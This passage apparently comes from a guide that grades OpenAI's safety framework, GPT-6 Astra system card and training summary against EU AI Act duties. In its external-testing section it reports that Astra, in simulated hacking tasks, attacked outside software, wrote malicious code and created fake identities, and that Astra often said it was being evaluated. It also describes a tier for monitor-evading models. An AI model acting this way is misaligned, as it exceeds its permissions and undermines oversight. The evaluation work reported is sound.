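| 1.1(2)(c) | Estimates of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Nothing | Unmatched |
| 1.1(2)(d) | Whether and how outside input, including from governments, affects the decision to proceed | Outside experts may advise its internal Safety Advisory Group | Partial |
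| 1.1(4) | How the company updates the framework and confirms the new version | Legal staff oversee updates, but the text names nobody who approves them | Partial |
| 1.3 | A changelog, version number and date for every update | A changelog for material updates | Partial |
| 1.3 | A review at least every 12 months | A review at least every 12 months | Full |
| 1.4 | An unredacted copy for the AI Office within five business days | Nothing | Unmatched |

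For the row on mitigations at each tier, the Code calls for a company to describe the safeguards it would add when a model reaches a given risk tier, meaning a level of dangerous capability. OpenAI says that safeguards should match capability but lists none for any tier. This row is therefore unmatched under the rule of choosing the lower grade unless the text explicitly supports the higher one, though a reader could call it a partial match. METR's example shows what a full match could look like. It pairs a tier for autonomous cyberattacks with a named security level that the company must reach before developing such a model, and with identity checks on users before releasing it.

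The row on estimated dates is simpler because OpenAI's document contains no estimates. Under the Code, a company should give them for every risk that has tiers and state the assumptions behind them. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other developers. Such estimates reveal how fast a company expects to progress, so OpenAI may have removed them from the public summary as commercially sensitive, but a customer or researcher cannot tell. The AI Office can check the full Framework, while others can use this row to record a request to OpenAI for the estimates.

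The blank for Measure 1.4 is less suspicious because the measure concerns a private submission, which a company could make on time without mentioning it in public.

METR's example is again more specific than OpenAI's framework about trigger points. It calls for lighter evaluations at each doubling of effective computing power, after each phase of post-training and before the company gives a model new tools, among other points. OpenAI mentions the release of an updated model and a suspected change in a model's risk profile, but qualifies both with "may".

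OpenAI's text also has no version number or date, so only the mapper's saved copy and its hash reliably identify the version graded here.

### Commitments 2 and 3: identifying and analysing risks

| Measure | What the Code requires | What OpenAI states | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | A structured search for risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society | Structured processes, with a definition centred on deaths and property loss | Partial |
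| 2.1 | Inclusion of the four specified risks | All four | Full |
| 2.2 | Scenarios for each risk | It develops risk scenarios and threat models | Full |
| 3.1 | Information that does not depend on one model | Literature reviews, market analyses and outside research | Full |
| 3.2 | State-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing | State-of-the-art evaluations of specific threats | Partial |
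| 3.3 | A model of how each risk could arise | Risk modelling, but only an early approach to harmful manipulation | Partial |
| 3.4 | An estimate of the probability and severity of each risk | Estimates for three of the four risks | Partial |
| 3.5 | Monitoring after release | Threat intelligence, automated detection and human review | Full |
| 3.5 | Free access for independent evaluators after release, and published criteria for choosing them | Nothing | Unmatched |
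| Appendix 3.5 | Evaluations by independent outsiders | Outside experts "may" contribute | Partial |

#### The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The figures and much of the wording follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

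The AI Act defines systemic risk by general conditions, such as a significant impact on the EU market, without giving figures. The harm can be to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The two definitions only partly overlap. OpenAI's includes a disaster with no effect on the EU market, while the Act's can include harm that kills nobody, damages no property and builds up over many small events. For example, if thousands of companies relied on one advanced model that undermined their customers' privacy in the same way, no single incident would come near the figures in OpenAI's definition. Yet the Code lists privacy among the subjects a company must consider when it searches for systemic risks.

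OpenAI introduces the figures with "including", so they do not formally exclude smaller or different harms, but OpenAI does not otherwise explain "severe harm" in the document. Election interference, one of OpenAI's own examples, fits the figures badly because a successful campaign might cause no deaths or property damage. The row therefore gets a partial grade, with a note that the text does not show how OpenAI looks for risks to fundamental rights.

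#### Outside experts

OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from external experts, who could include independent evaluators. The Code, by contrast, requires independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed the process. The second is when the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

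OpenAI's passage uses the word "input", which can mean a conversation or a commissioned report, whereas the Code requires an evaluation. The Code also defines "independent" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. OpenAI's passage only mentions the practice, so it falls short of the required grade.

A system card may well show that outsiders tested a particular model, and the row for that model can then get a higher grade. OpenAI also has a reason to write cautiously here, because SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own published frameworks. A company that uses one document for both laws takes on less legal risk in California by writing "may" instead of "will", but this makes the document weaker evidence in the EU.

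### Commitments 4 to 6: acceptable risk, safeguards and security

| Measure | What the Code requires | What OpenAI states | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Measurable tiers for cyber offence | Three tiers | Full |
| 4.1 | Measurable tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers, the upper two describing chemical or biological threats | Partial |
| 4.1 | Measurable tiers for loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Partial |
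| 4.1 | Measurable tiers for harmful manipulation | No tiers | Unmatched |
| 4.1 | An explanation of how the tiers decide what is acceptable, and why they are adequate | A "holistic judgment" that takes the tiers into account | Partial |
| 4.1 | A safety margin | It has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out | Full |
| 4.2 | No development, release or use unless the risk is acceptable, with restriction or recall if necessary | No deployment without further mitigation, and nothing on recall | Partial |
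| 5.1 | Safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks | Appropriate safeguards, with no promise of robustness | Partial |
| 6.1 | A security goal that names the expected attackers | An aim to protect weights and data, with no outside attackers named | Partial |
| 6.2 | The security measures in Appendix 4, or equivalents | Many of the measures | Partial |

The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's document does not state which tiers its current models have reached, so the mapper has to check each model's system card.

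#### Harmful manipulation

The section on harmful manipulation contains no risk tiers, although the contents page lists it under "Risk tiers" with the other three risks. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that system-wide safeguards, such as monitoring after release, may address the risk better than testing a model beforehand.

Whether a model can sway public opinion depends on who uses it, how many people they reach and what those people already believe. Anthropic's test of an online influence campaign was inconclusive partly because it had to use simulated people. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office met the Code's signatories in July 2026 and discussed how evidence from actual use could support monitoring and complement evaluations before release.

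Complementing evaluations is different from replacing them, however. Under the Code, a company may use criteria other than tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four that every signatory must consider. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, and tiers for it are possible, since Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 compares the model's score with a threshold for this risk. OpenAI's argument may be reasonable, but the row is unmatched.

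This omission affects several other rows. OpenAI does not estimate the probability or severity of harmful manipulation, and its process for accepting risk relies on reviewing each category's tiers, which do not exist for manipulation. A mapper should link these rows in the notes so that readers do not take them for unrelated failures.

#### Tiers that are hard to measure

The Code requires measurable tiers, but OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control may be hard to measure. It describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its evasion of human control. Such a model might also hide this ability from its testers, and OpenAI does not explain in the document how it would measure the tier.

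METR's example tier for cyber offence is easier to check. A model reaches it when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. OpenAI's cyber tiers are less exact but describe capabilities that evaluators can try to observe, such as finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened systems without human help. These descriptions are enough for a full match, although a stricter reader might want a numerical threshold.

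#### The security goal

Measure 6.1 requires a company to specify which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code defines the second group as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. A reader can ask whether the company's security measures would stop such a team.

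OpenAI states what it wants to protect, including model weights, training data and customer data. It describes measures against insiders but names no outside attackers and no level of attacker skill or funding that it expects to withstand. It mentions ISO 27001 certification and external audits, which show that outside auditors have examined its security controls but not which attackers those controls could keep out.

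The measures themselves match the Code better. Four of OpenAI's headings almost repeat those of Appendix 4. The text covers encryption, multi-factor authentication, rate limits, staff screening and sandboxes, but lacks several of the Code's details. The Code specifies a registry of every device that stores model weights, 256-bit encryption and a review of access rights at least every six months, while OpenAI mentions encryption and "regular review". A crosswalk for a security team should give each of these items its own row.

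### Commitment 8: who is responsible

| Measure | What the Code requires | What OpenAI states | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Someone to oversee how the company manages systemic risk | The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Full |
| 8.1 | Someone to own the risks, meaning to manage them and the response to incidents | Response teams, but no responsible executive | Partial |
| 8.1 | Someone to support and monitor the process | Legal and compliance reviews | Partial |
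| 8.1 | Someone to assure the board that the process is adequate | Nothing specific | Unmatched |
| 8.2 | Enough staff, money, information and computing power for these people | Nothing | Unmatched |
| 8.3 | A healthy risk culture | Nothing | Unmatched |

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for compliance with the Code. Its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. This wording is enough for a full match on oversight, but OpenAI does not state what information the directors receive about a new model or whether they could stop its release.

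Other people at OpenAI clearly have such power. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the Code, records that the board's Safety and Security Committee "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions no comparable power for the Irish directors and refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's older framework for more detail on deployment decisions. A mapper needs to read that appendix before concluding that nobody owns the risks.

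The Code also presumes that a signatory has fulfilled Measure 8.1 if, among other things, it has a specific board committee or a suitable independent body overseeing systemic risk, and an executive monitoring that risk who does not also run research or products. Whether the whole board of a subsidiary counts as such a committee or body is debatable, but OpenAI can still meet the measure without the presumption.

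The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) should help to settle such points. Published on 28 October, five months after OpenAI's document, it focuses on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. The report confirms that a framework must describe how the company allocates all four responsibilities, and it includes a detailed checklist. It interprets the measure by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and by *effet utile*, the principle that EU law should have practical effect. On this reading, naming a board would probably not be enough if the board lacked the information or authority needed for oversight. The checklist is a better basis for these rows than the Code's text alone, so any grades given for Commitment 8 before October are worth redoing.

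### The overall result

| Commitment | Full | Partial | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Identifying risks | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Analysing risks | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4. Accepting risks | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5. Safety mitigations | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Security | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8. Responsibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 18 | 8 |

Coverage is 18/35, or 51%, when each partial match counts as half a point, compared with 63% for the same document against Article 55. A second reader could reasonably grade some rows differently. For example, coverage would rise to 54% if the rows on mitigations at each tier and on assurance became partial matches.

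More than half of the rows are partial, mostly because OpenAI describes a general practice but leaves out a detail that the Code calls for. Many of these rows might be complete if checked against the full Framework. It is less likely to include the missing tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI says its approach to this risk is still at an early stage.

### Adapting a framework or writing a second one

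OpenAI already had a safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, when it wrote this document. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called that framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. Anthropic had also published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls "our voluntary safety policy".

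A company can instead revise its existing framework until it meets the Code. This was a realistic option for Anthropic, since its statement on signing the Code described the required frameworks as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025) compared the Code with one framework each from Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) and xAI (August 2025). These comparisons are a useful starting point for a mapper, but they need checking against the companies' current documents. In the companion table on governance, the entry on Google DeepMind's oversight councils still cites version 2.0. The same table records no oversight body in xAI's framework.

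A separate compliance document is easier to map because its order and wording follow the law. OpenAI's definition of cyber offence, for example, repeats the Code's almost word for word. This shows that OpenAI read the Code, but reveals little about what the company does. The company's omissions can be more useful. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. OpenAI's version omits the quoted phrase but keeps the rest of the requirement.

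A company's two safety documents can also diverge. OpenAI acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its other document. Anthropic's two documents cover different risks. According to the Anthropic Transparency Hub, as updated in July 2026, the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The Frontier Compliance Framework also covers cyber offence, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. Someone who mapped only the Responsible Scaling Policy, the older of the two, would report several gaps that the Frontier Compliance Framework fills.

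A crosswalk can also become outdated. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of the compliance framework did not list harmful manipulation among its risks, but the hub did by July 2026, so a crosswalk based on the announcement would now be wrong on that risk.

With a single framework, the staff who decide on releases work from the same text that regulators read. But SB 53 can make voluntary promises in that text enforceable, which gives the company a reason to remove promises that go beyond the law. Keeping a separate voluntary policy protects its more ambitious promises but leaves them without the same legal force. For a crosswalk, it is best to grade the compliance document first, then search the voluntary policy for anything that could fill the remaining gaps, and record which document each match relies on.

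### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Each signatory to the Code defines its own risk tiers and describes how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't state how likely a disaster may be before a company must hold back a model, so a company could set a lenient limit, stay within it and earn a full match in a crosswalk.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office can now demand documents and run its own evaluations, but enforces the rules against definitions that are hard to compare and that it has little power over. Lena adds that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions.

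GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* similarly finds that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, so their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The choice of baseline can affect how a company classifies a model. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A company that compared the same model with today's tools, which include other AI models, would probably find less additional help and might place the model in a lower tier.

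The Code lets companies set their own risk criteria, but they must defend their choices to a regulator. A signatory must include a safety margin, and it must justify its criteria to the AI Office in its framework and its decision on each model in the Model Report. If the AI Office is not persuaded, it can ask for more evidence or request corrective measures. The Code also requires every signatory to set criteria for harmful manipulation, though each decides where to draw the line.

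There is also a case for leaving the limits to companies at this stage, because a numerical limit set by the Code in 2025 might have been the wrong one. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it argued that different risks need different methods and that the industry is still working out how to assess them. Anthropic had revised its own policy several times as it came to understand the threats better, once to clarify which attackers its security standard covered.

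This reply depends on a regulator that can tell a good justification from a bad one. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had doubts about that. In a July 2025 statement published with the Code, they praised the AI Office's staff but supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The reply also offers little to anyone outside the AI Office. OpenAI states in its public document that it records a justification for accepting each model's risks, but it does not explain there why its tiers would keep those risks acceptable.

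Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without requiring companies to make particular ones. A crosswalk can already do some of this with an extra column that records the choices behind each match, such as the baseline year, the harm threshold and who makes the final decision. For example, two companies might both get a full match for their biological tiers, and the column would show that one used a 2021 baseline and the other a present-day one.

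## Mapping system cards and model documentation to the reporting duties

Reports on a single model can provide evidence that a developer has completed safety work, which a safety framework lacks. Developers publish some of that evidence in system cards, but the Act and the Code of Practice require several other documents about each model, most of which go to a regulator or a customer.

### The four outputs of Article 53

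Article 53 requires model providers to produce technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy with no specified recipient, and a public summary of the training content. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, and Annex XII lists the minimum information for companies that build on the model.

Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act both cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, licence, training data, and what another company needs to integrate it. Annex XI also covers how the provider built the model: the main design choices and the reasons for them, the amount of data and how the provider selected it, the computing power and time used for training, and the energy consumed. Annex XII adds practical details for customers, such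 as the maximum size of inputs and outputs and the external hardware or software the model can work with. Completing the Annex XII list may not be enough, because Article 53(1)(b) also requires the information to give customers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

For models with systemic risk, the second part of Annex XI requires providers to describe their evaluations in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing, adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

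The exemption for open-source models covers only the documentation in the two annexes and does not apply to models with systemic risk. To qualify, the provider must use a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. An exempt provider still needs a copyright policy and a public training summary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the summary is compulsory for all providers. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that grades these summaries, lists OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS among the models that need a summary but for which the lab could not find one.

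### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's Transparency chapter combines the contents of both annexes in a single form. Signatories enter the model's properties, distribution, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. The form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Training compute and energy use, for example, are for the authorities only, since Annex XII does not include them.

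According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the AI Office can request information on behalf of a national authority only when that authority strictly needs it for its supervisory work. The main example is an authority checking a high-risk system whose provider did not develop the underlying model.

A crosswalk should copy these marks into its recipient column. Readers can then see that the company had no duty to publish the figure missing next to "training compute". A blank next to "licence" is more useful to a customer, who is entitled to that information and can ask for it.

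### What goes into a Model Report

The Model Report under Commitment 7 of the Code has five parts:

- a description of the model, its expected uses, its versions and how the company intends it to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company gives the model)
- the reasons for going ahead with it
- the results of the risk assessment, with the safety and security measures
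- available reports from independent outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any
- any material changes the model brings to the wider risk landscape, for example because people find its reasoning harder to read

In the second part, the company must explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margin it has left. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold and describe how it reached the decision, including any role outsiders played.

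The third part must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let the AI Office interpret the model's behaviour for itself instead of relying on the company's scores.

The report is due before the model reaches the market. The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in risk. One report can cover several closely related models, and a company can refer to documents that the AI Office already has. The Future of Life Institute notes that small and medium-sized companies may provide less detail. All signatories must keep the report up to date after release.

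### A system card against the two annexes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a demanding test because it is long and covers a model that OpenAI described as its most capable broad release. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026, the day it placed the model on the EU market, and revised it several times that month, partly to correct some health scores. The grades below apply to the version with changes up to 29 September and cover only the ten sections on Astra, not the later ones on other products. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which OpenAI has since published for a newer generation, needs its own grades.

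The rows follow the items in the annexes, with a few combined. A full match requires the information itself.

| Item | Annex | What the card contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and types of system | XI, XII | Coding, browsing and office work, but no list of intended uses | Partial |
| Acceptable use policy | XI, XII | A reference to usage policies that prohibit malicious activity | Partial |
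| Release date and distribution | XI, XII | The date, ChatGPT, Codex and the API, but not Amazon's AWS | Partial |
| Architecture and number of parameters | XI, XII | Nothing | Unmatched |
| Types and format of inputs and outputs | XI, XII | Tests with text and images, but no specification | Partial |
| Licence | XI, XII | Nothing | Unmatched |
| Technical means of integration | XI, XII | A few API features, such as safety alerts | Partial |
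| Type, origin and curation of data | XI, XII | "Diverse datasets", filtered to reduce personal information | Partial |
| Interaction with other hardware and software, and relevant versions | XII | Tools and plugins, but no versions | Partial |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | XII | Nothing | Unmatched |
| Design and training choices, with reasons | XI | Reinforcement learning, with few details | Partial |
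| Amount and selection of data, and checks for bias | XI | No amounts, selection criteria or bias checks | Unmatched |
| Training compute and time | XI | Nothing | Unmatched |
| Energy use | XI | Nothing | Unmatched |
| Evaluation methods and results | XI, systemic risk | Methods, thresholds, scores and limitations | Full |
| Adversarial testing | XI, systemic risk | Internal and external tests, with results | Full |
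| Alignment and fine-tuning | XI, systemic risk | A general account | Partial |
| System architecture | XI, systemic risk | The layers of safeguards, but not the whole system | Partial |

Annex XI has sixteen rows here, with two full matches, nine partial and five unmatched, or 41% coverage. Annex XII has ten rows, with seven partial matches and three unmatched, or 35%. The card covers the four systemic-risk rows of Annex XI much better (75%) than the other twelve (29%). OpenAI wrote the card mainly to report on safety testing, so customers will find little technical description of the model in it.

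#### Training compute, energy and data

OpenAI gives no training compute for Astra. The one large compute figure in the card is an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. That compute was used for testing, so it does not belong in the training row. Annex XI lets a provider that does not know its energy use estimate it from the computing resources used, but an outsider cannot do this without the training compute figure.

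The card describes the training data in a single sentence. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the digital policy campaign group Open Future observed that OpenAI and Google had already published similarly brief descriptions with GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and that these did not remotely resemble what the AI Office's template requires. OpenAI now publishes a separate training summary, which a mapper should grade on its own before using it to fill gaps in the card.

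#### Evaluation methods

The biological tests show why the evaluation row gets a full match. One has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%, based on the most common expert answers. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI publishes both figures, explains the adjustment and warns that the test may be saturated.

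Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treats it as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the second-highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Readers can see how the scores led to that classification and can disagree with it.

The card also reports completed tests that can be added to the earlier crosswalk between OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Article 55. If the rows on model evaluation, adversarial testing and test documentation become full matches for Astra, coverage rises from 63% to 75%. The row on state-of-the-art methods remains a partial match because it still requires a legal judgement.

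### The same card against the Model Report

| Measure | What the Model Report must contain | What the card contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Architecture, capabilities, tendencies and development | Capabilities and behaviour at length, but no architecture | Partial |
| 7.1 | Past and expected uses | Internal coding work and some product uses | Partial |
| 7.1 | Versions and differences in their safeguards | Standard, more restricted and trusted-user settings | Full |
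| 7.1 | Intended behaviour, including the system prompt | References to its Model Spec, but no system prompt | Partial |
| 7.2 | Why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | A statement that safeguards are sufficient, with supporting evidence | Partial |
| 7.2 | Conditions under which that reasoning would fail | Nothing specific | Unmatched |
| 7.2 | How the company decided, and any outside input | The internal bodies involved, but not how outsiders affected the decision | Partial |
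| 7.3 | Risk identification, modelling and estimates | Threat models for biological, chemical and cyber risks | Partial |
| 7.3 | Evaluation results and methods | Detailed results, some with human baselines | Full |
| 7.3 | Five random samples from each evaluation | A few selected examples | Unmatched |
| 7.3 | Access and resources given to evaluators | Details for some evaluators | Partial |
| 7.3 | Safety measures and their limitations | Several layers, with known gaps | Full |
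| 7.3 | Security goal and measures | Measures, but no named level of attacker | Partial |
| 7.3 | Plans for developing the model over the next six months | Nothing specific | Unmatched |
| 7.4 | Outside evaluators' reports and why the company chose them | Summaries of findings, with little on selection | Partial |
| 7.5 | Material changes to the risk landscape | A decline in how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning | Partial |

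The result is three full matches, ten partial matches and three unmatched rows, or 50% coverage. The row on samples is unmatched because it calls for random samples, which are meant to show what is typical, whereas OpenAI chose its examples to illustrate particular failures.

#### The release decision

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. In one test, it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and developed a working attack within 12 hours, without expert guidance. Readers would therefore expect a careful explanation of why release was acceptable.

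OpenAI describes two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm. An attacker could misuse it, or the model could take a harmful action that nobody authorised. The card describes a safeguard for each step, including training the model to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous answers, restrictions on risky accounts and monitoring for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI admits some weaknesses, for example that this monitoring runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before the system intervenes.

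OpenAI's section on safeguards publicly summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which informed a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group and then its leadership's decision that the safeguards were "sufficient". The card omits the final step of the argument, which is to state how much risk remains and what margin separates that risk from an unacceptable level. Counting refusals as correct answers is cautious, but it adds a margin to OpenAI's classification of the model's capabilities, not to its decision about whether to release the model.

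The internal report may contain the missing reasoning and may share much of its text with the Model Report, but nothing in the card shows that they are the same document. The mapper should keep the partial grade and note which document to request.

#### External testing

Under OpenAI's framework, outside experts "may" contribute, and they did test Astra. The nonprofit SecureBio tested its biological capabilities, and the security company Irregular tested its cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested whether Astra would act against its instructions or deceive people.

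Some findings are unflattering. OpenAI reports that AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. In some runs, the model attacked outside software projects, wrote malicious code and created fake identities to get the code accepted. The model did this in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

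The testing does not cover every systemic risk. The card reports no tests of harmful manipulation, either by OpenAI or by outsiders, and OpenAI's framework has no tiers for that risk. SecureBio's work covers only the biological part of a category that also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The depth of the tests also matters. Apollo had three days to test Astra and found few cases of misbehaviour, but in about half the samples at the highest effort setting, Astra stated in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. A crosswalk that recorded only "external testing: yes" would omit this warning, so the row's note should include the evaluator's own conclusion.

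### What a system card cannot do, and where it goes further than the law

OpenAI could fill several rows of the crosswalk by adding the parameter count, training compute and energy use to its next system card. A system card cannot meet other duties, because they require an action or a separate document. A signatory has to send the Model Report to the AI Office, answer customers' requests and keep its documentation for ten years. It must also complete the training summary on the AI Office's template and put its copyright policy into practice.

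A public card also has to leave out information that could help an attacker. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into because the flaws might remain unpatched. It also did not publish its detailed scenarios for biological attacks. The AI Office may need these details to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI treats the system card and the legal documentation as separate. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) lists both among OpenAI's resources for customers preparing for the Act. Customers can request model documentation through a form on OpenAI's help page, *EU AI Act*, and use the documentation to fill blanks in the Annex XII rows.

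The card goes beyond the Act's requirements in other areas. Neither annex specifically requires scores on medical questions, separate safety tests for users under 18 or a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. The Act doesn't require a provider to publish its evaluation results either.

Some of this extra material is still useful for compliance. A company building a medical assistant on Astra could use the health scores and the tests for factual errors to understand the model's limitations, which is one purpose of Article 53(1)(b). A crosswalk from the document to the law should therefore link these passages to that duty as supporting evidence. The newer GPT-6.2 card should make this sorting easier, since its contents page separates the evaluations that informed OpenAI's capability classifications from "additional informational assessments".

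### The training-content summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page form dated the day before the model's release. It follows the template that the European Commission published in July 2025 as a "common minimal baseline" for all providers. The table lists grades for the main entries.

| Template item | OpenAI's entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, model and EU market date | All three | Full |
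| Size of the training data | The highest band for text, images, audio and video | Full |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl for text, and a general description of the rest | Partial |
| Commercial licences with rights holders | "Other" instead of yes or no | Partial |
| Other private datasets | Yes, with a general description | Full |
| Crawler name, behaviour and collection period | GPTBot, its rules and approximate dates | Full |
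| Most relevant domains crawled | Types of website, but no domain names | Unmatched |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Full |
| Synthetic data | Three named OpenAI models, and a description of others | Full |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | A description of the measures for each | Full |

Most boxes contain an answer, but the answers are weakest on what rights holders most need to know. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially under copyright and data protection law. The template calls for the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content taken. OpenAI instead lists categories such as "community and general-interest sites". The owner of a cooking forum could not tell from these categories whether GPTBot had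 collected the forum's pages.

The entry on licences is similarly unclear. OpenAI ticks "Other" and writes that it enters into broad partnerships, which may include access to non-public content. The crawling period begins in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. OpenAI does not explain the date, but the data may include older archives.

A disclosure can fully match the template and still be uninformative when the template requires little detail. The top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a short piece of text). Maynard, who keeps a dataset of summaries that follow the template, points out that this puts GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the same band as an open model with three billion parameters. Reporting the band satisfies the template but does not tell the AI Office how much training data was used, which Annex XI requires.

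The AI Accountability Lab gave this summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lower grade for usefulness fits the pattern in the table, where OpenAI answers most questions but leaves out the details that a rights holder could act on.

Even so, the summary describes the types and sources of data well enough to complete that row in both annexes, and its size bands make the Annex XI row on the amount of data a partial match. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also names AWS as a distribution channel, which the system card does not. Adding these two documents to the system card raises coverage from 41% to 50% for Annex XI and from 35% to 45% for Annex XII.

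An independent listing, also called *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a maximum input of about a million tokens and describes the licence as proprietary. These entries would fill two more gaps, but the crosswalk is for grading OpenAI's own disclosures, so the mapper should use the listing only as a lead and look for the same facts in OpenAI's developer documentation.

### The copyright policy

The Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, so an outsider may have to piece the policy together from other documents. The table compares the Code's five copyright measures with OpenAI's training summary and its help page on the Act.

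| Measure | What the Code requires | What OpenAI states | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | A single written policy that the company keeps current and follows | Several practices, but no policy text | Partial |
| 1.2 | No bypassing of paywalls, and no crawling of recognised piracy sites | A crawler "not designed" to bypass paywalls, and a US list of piracy sites | Partial |
| 1.3 | Respect for robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs | Respect for robots.txt, with no other protocol named | Partial |
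| 1.4 | Measures against infringing outputs | Nothing | Unmatched |
| 1.5 | A contact point and a way to complain | An online form for copyright complaints | Full |

The second row is easy to overgrade because OpenAI uses nearly the same words as the Code when it says it filters out websites that authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers. But the Code refers to sites recognised by courts or public authorities in the EU and the European Economic Area, while OpenAI names a list from the US Trade Representative and uses it only "as a signal". The two sets of sites may overlap heavily, though a site that only a European court has identified could be missing from the American list.

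The blank for infringing outputs is weaker evidence of a gap, because the training summary covers training data and there is no reason to expect it to discuss outputs. OpenAI may address them in its terms of use or in an internal policy. This row should name the two documents searched and record a request for the policy itself. The AI Office can require OpenAI to provide it, while a rights holder can only ask.

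## Adding the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 to the table

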